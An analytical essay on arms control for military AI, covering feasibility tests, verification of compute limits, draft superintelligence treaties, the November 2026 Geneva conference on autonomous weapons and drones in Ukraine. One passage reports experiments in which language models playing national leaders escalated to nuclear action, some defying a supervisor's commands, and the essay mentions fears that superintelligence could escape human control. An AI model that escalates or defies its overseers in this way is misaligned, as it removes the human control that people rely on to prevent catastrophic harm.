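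Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. They expect that a determined state could currently get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors. The continuous monitoring that Scharre and Lamberth hoped for in 2022 now has a detailed design, but engineers have yet to build or test much of it.

The research also leaves out much of what worries campaigners. It deals with the largest AI systems and deliberately avoids small-scale computing, so it would not help inspectors find a targeting program small enough to run on a drone. Even for large systems, a state might prove it had stayed below a computing limit without showing that its AI was safe. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a useful limit as a separate problem.

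Better instruments may not settle the political argument either. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between assurance and secrecy would apply there too, even with better analysis, because tools that detect more violations also let inspectors infer more about everything else. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

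Daley's precedent is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States bargained over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Daley argues by analogy and assumes that both countries would want the warning such an agreement provides, but his argument is a useful reminder that verification is not only an engineering problem.

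### Is AI in a "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are more pessimistic in *Dual Use Deception*. They too start from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and they identify two factors that make it worse. The first is how hard it is for outsiders to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because they need closer monitoring when they can't. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement doesn't cover. They expect arms control to fail in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

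The history of rockets and satellites shows how a technology can move in or out of that zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their space programme and their missiles, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles. Satellites moved out of the zone. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

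Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other military and civilian activity, so inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is why states accepted intrusive inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They published their criteria, but they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, a weakness shared by Scharre's table of historical cases. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because the evidence of military use will be hidden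 in code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that states will refuse to reveal it.

Scharre and Lamberth wrote before Vaynman and Volpe's article appeared, but their report can be used to answer it. Scharre and Lamberth don't propose limiting AI as a whole, and Vaynman and Volpe didn't test their theory on anything comparably broad. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies such as electricity that only improve other weapons. They say that including these would have favoured their theory, but admit that states have little to gain from limiting them. Their own cases also show that the result depends heavily on how broadly a technology is defined. They place motor vehicles in the dead zone, with no agreements, but find several agreements on armoured vehicles, which states limited without having to limit engines.

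Vaynman and Volpe count anti-satellite weapons as a failure because they look for agreements, while Scharre and Lamberth look for restraint and list the same weapons as a tacit success. Their practical advice is more similar than their conclusions suggest, since Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behaviour where states can't verify limits on capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done.

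This reply works best for AI in machines with visible military features, such as a tank's armour and gun. It helps little with cyber operations, where the weapon is code. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the dead zone for the whole period since 1969, and none of the four routes to verification offers an obvious solution.

### Small drones and nuclear command compared

Scharre and Lamberth do not apply every factor in their test to any single use of AI. They suggest a ban on small armed drones and observe that a rival could not see limits on AI in nuclear command. The rest of the comparison below applies their factors but goes beyond their text. It uses two hypothetical rules: nobody may have or use armed drones below a certain weight, and a human must make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

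| Factor | No small armed drones | Human decision on every nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | High, as drones are cheap and have many uses | Probably low, as leaders want to keep the decision |
| Perceived horribleness | Swarms that hunt people | Nuclear war through a machine's error |
| Reciprocity | Possible in war, as victims see the attack | Weak, as a violation stays hidden |
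| Clarity | Clear wording, but civilian drones can be armed | Clear wording, but AI may shape the advice leaders receive |
| Capacity to comply | Hard, as many units use drones | Easier, as few people control a launch |
| Verification | Use is visible, but stocks are hard to identify | Rivals cannot observe it |
| States needed | Many | The nine with nuclear weapons |
| Path dependence | Bans on mines and cluster munitions | Nuclear treaties, mostly on weapons and tests |

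A ban on small armed drones removes the need to prove whether a drone is "smart", but inspectors must still distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards because military and civilian models had become so alike and so common. A state could keep a large stock of civilian drones and arm them when war came. A ban on any use would be easier to police than a ban on possession, and it would avoid the partial limits that broke down in earlier wars. But armies would have to give up a cheap and effective weapon while fighting, and only the fear of retaliation would hold them to the ban.

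The nuclear rule would require much less of states, but nobody could check compliance. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret systems a state owns, and a limit on compute would not help if the software needed only a few chips. The rule might last because each government wants to stay in control, whatever its rivals do. A government that feels this way has little need to verify anyone else's compliance. But if every nuclear power feels this way, the agreement restrains nobody and is not a success by Scharre and Lamberth's definition. The rule would matter most for a government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack and was tempted to automate its response, and that government would have the strongest reason to hide that it had done so.

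## Reception, later proposals and diplomacy since 2022

Direct criticism of Scharre and Lamberth's report is scarce, and several later proposals for limiting AI address similar issues without citing it. Someone posted its introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, where it drew no comments.

### Who used the report

Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, makes the clearest use of the report's two-part test. The review examines 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. In places it only lists the report, for instance among works that describe a military arms race as a possible part of AI competition. But it also takes up the report's argument that states should limit specific, well-defined capabilities, chosen by "mutual desirability and technical feasibility".

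Hatz's summary is narrower than the original. Scharre and Lamberth describe feasibility as a matter of "sociopolitical factors", and verification is only one of its four parts. Someone who knew the test only from Hatz might think better monitoring was enough to make a limit feasible, and overlook whether soldiers could obey it or how many governments had to agree. Hatz also cites the report on the difficulty of verifying software, and contrasts such doubts with a 2023 paper by Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers. Baker thought verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states focused on chips.

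The US State Department's International Security Advisory Board released a 68-page study of AI and arms control in November 2023. The department had requested it in October 2022, the month Scharre and Lamberth's report came out, so the report probably didn't prompt it. Judging by Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board also focused on a different question, which was how AI would affect the control of other weapons. It found that AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear programmes early, but would probably make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. A test for agreements on military AI is of limited help with chemical and biological weapons, because a private group could use a civilian system to develop them.

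Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, make a similar argument in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, though they don't cite the report. They want AI researchers to develop the verification tools that arms control specialists lack. Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation and agree on what the reading means, but no comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely.

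Fujimoto and Benz see the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning for AI. Governments and companies worldwide do biological research, most of which has both civilian and military uses, and decades of talks have failed to produce a formal verification system. Scharre and Lamberth count the same convention among the successes of arms control, despite violations. The two judgements are compatible, because a treaty can restrain states even without a way to prove that they comply. But the ban on biological weapons also benefits from an old revulsion against poison and disease, and most military uses of AI provoke no similar reaction.

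Fujimoto and Benz add that states may lack the capacity to comply with a limit because their software might break it against orders. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

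They conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies used such models today. That goes too far. A cap on missiles would still work if a general took bad advice from an AI model, and a government can keep AI out of the decision to fire. The experiments are better evidence for limiting which decisions AI may make.

### What Scharre has said since

Scharre discussed arms control at length in July 2024 on Carnegie Council's podcast *AI & Warfare* (2024). The programme was introduced as offering cautions about applying traditional ideas of arms control to AI, including the analogies of the arms race and deterrence. Scharre's caution was mostly about the arms race analogy. He said the world was not in an AI arms race, because the best independent estimates put the US military's AI spending at about one per cent of its budget.

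He was more favourable to the nuclear analogy. Several institutions had together slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while making civilian nuclear energy more widely available, and he thought this a good model. He compared advanced chips to plutonium and enriched uranium, which are also physical inputs that governments can control. He also noted that the United States had shared with its rivals a technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and suggested looking for AI safety measures worth sharing in the same way.

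Scharre's priorities had changed since the report. When asked what he most wanted from international rules, he put first the safety of the most capable AI systems, which he said worried him more than autonomous weapons did. He wanted independent testers and common standards, somewhat like those in civil aviation. Chip controls suit this aim well because the most advanced systems need tens of thousands of chips. Scharre thought such controls would not affect 99 per cent of AI applications. That 99 per cent probably includes much battlefield AI, however, so his optimism about chip controls does not extend to small armed drones.

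Scharre's views on military AI had changed less. He still thought "no AI" and "no autonomy" were impractical rules, and he doubted anyone could keep such a widely available technology from states that ignore the laws of war. He saw room for arms control on some aspects of military AI, and for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without limiting weapons. He had taken part in private talks on both with experts from rival countries.

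He also warned that militaries may not keep using AI as they first intended. He cited the American submarine campaign after Pearl Harbor as a precedent, and saw a possible parallel in press allegations, which the Israeli military denied, about Israel's use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. If he is right, a military's careful peacetime policy on AI is weak evidence of what it will do in a desperate war.

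### Treaties to limit advanced AI itself

Some researchers want states to limit not only military uses of AI but also the most advanced AI in general, including systems built by civilian companies. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, which they believe could escape human control.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a treaty that would prohibit AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and regulate those above 10²¹. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed the same ceiling for training, with approval and monitoring above 10²². It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence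 until researchers can make it safe. Their agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility.

Neither draft cites the report. Scher and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' work on verification and a later CNAS study of controls built into chips. They evidently found CNAS's technical research more useful than its history of arms control. Applying the 2022 test to these drafts therefore extends it beyond its subject.

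The number of states involved partly favours the drafts. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the first seats on a governing council, because most frontier development happens in those two countries. But the two could not sustain the halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a developer elsewhere might catch up a couple of years into a joint one. They would therefore press every other country to join and deny AI chips to those that refused. Miotti's treaty would take effect once any two states ratified it, and members could leave on six months' notice.

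Countries outside the council may object to such an arrangement much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Hatz describes research on the plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States has the opposite reason to object to Scher and colleagues' agreement, since they admit it would give up the American lead.

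Desirability is harder to judge because superintelligence could be worth more to a state than any weapon in the historical cases and, if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, more terrible too. Governments would also have to act on a forecast, with no event like Ypres or Hiroshima to persuade them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with transparency measures.

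A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations looks like a clear line, but its meaning would change every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold annually. After *n* years, a system that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

This reaches 10²² after about 4.2 years. By then, a developer could build the equivalent of a forbidden system without permission. To deal with this, Miotti would have members review the thresholds at least once a year, while Scher and colleagues would restrict research to stop the algorithmic progress itself. Both solutions are more complicated than a rule like "no gas", because annual reviews mean repeated bargaining over a number and a research ban requires officials to decide which ideas lead towards superintelligence.

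Reciprocity is a deeper problem, because a state may have no chance to respond if its rival's first superintelligence decides the contest or escapes control. Scher and colleagues say that even one breakout cannot be allowed. Members of their proposed agreement would have to act on early signs, such as hidden chips or a forbidden training run, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project. Such an agreement relies far more on verification than the ban on gas did. It also creates a risk like that of August 1940, when a navigation error looked like a deliberate attack.

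Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before anyone uses it. By Scharre and Lamberth's standards the precedent is weak, because armies gave up little of value when they renounced those lasers. Scher and colleagues themselves write that precedents show an agreement is possible, not that it will work. Their draft avoids one of Scharre and Lamberth's objections to a general ban on military AI. It would let people keep using existing models and make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars, so governments would mainly be giving up systems they do not yet have.

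### Promises without a treaty

Governments have so far preferred much smaller steps. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy on 16 February 2023. According to the legal commentary *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, regulation had become more urgent because armies were already using uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and boats in Ukraine and elsewhere. The declaration sets out principles for using military AI, but it is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon. Its informality would not count against it in Scharre and Lamberth's test, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it changes how armies build or use AI.

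In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Two governments could agree more easily than all nine nuclear powers could, but neither can check the other's compliance. It was also a statement by two leaders, and Biden left office two months later. The statement may be most useful as a focal point, because an official who later proposed automating a launch would have to argue against a principle that both countries had publicly accepted.

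### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. UN secretary-general António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. At a week-long conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. They did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

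Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed immediate negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and campaigners wanted rules before the weapons became too common to regulate easily. Scharre and Lamberth similarly say that armies find it harder to give up weapons they already have.

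Russia and the United States have long argued that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Russia sees no need for a new treaty, particularly while states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. American officials have preferred non-binding principles and argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. Campaigners accuse both countries of blocking stronger language to preserve their own freedom of action.

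Scharre accepts part of the Russian and American case. He told the Carnegie Council that armies can clearly use autonomous weapons lawfully, but that the real question is whether they will, since governments differ widely in how much they care about avoiding civilian deaths. That is a good reason to doubt that existing law is enough, but also to doubt what a treaty could achieve, because the governments that care least about the existing rules are unlikely to respect new ones unless they fear retaliation.

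The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth considered this a weakness of the convention, and the November result supports their view. But consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because the ban on blinding lasers, one of the report's best examples of success, is a protocol to the same convention. States could agree to ban blinding lasers because few wanted them, while several major powers expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

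Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as the campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions did. Activists cited by ABC News said most countries supported work towards a new treaty, so supporters might well get one. It would probably be stronger than anything the CCW can produce, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join, and it might not change what they build or how they fight.

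### Autonomous weapons on the battlefield

Activists say that armies have already used armed drones that can strike targets independently, though only in a few instances. The claim is hard to check because a video of an explosion does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Soldiers steer many drones by radio, and others home in by themselves on a target that a person has chosen. Neither kind is an autonomous weapon, because a human selects the target.

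The war in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to automate more of the attack. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but jamming is less effective if software lets the drone continue alone. Scharre visited Ukraine before the 2024 podcast and saw companies demonstrating new technology to the armed forces. He described autonomy there as a response to jamming and said that war was speeding up innovation. In the terms of the test, jamming makes a ban less desirable to the countries at war because it raises the military value of autonomy.

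If the activists are right that use is still limited, then most armies don't yet depend on these weapons, and the warning about fielded weapons has not fully come true. Two more years of talks give armies time to adopt them, though regulation may still be possible. If Watts is right about weapons already in service, a rule about use would be easier to agree on in 2028 than a ban. But a rule that allowed autonomous attacks on some targets and forbade them on others would resemble the limits on bombing that collapsed in 1940.
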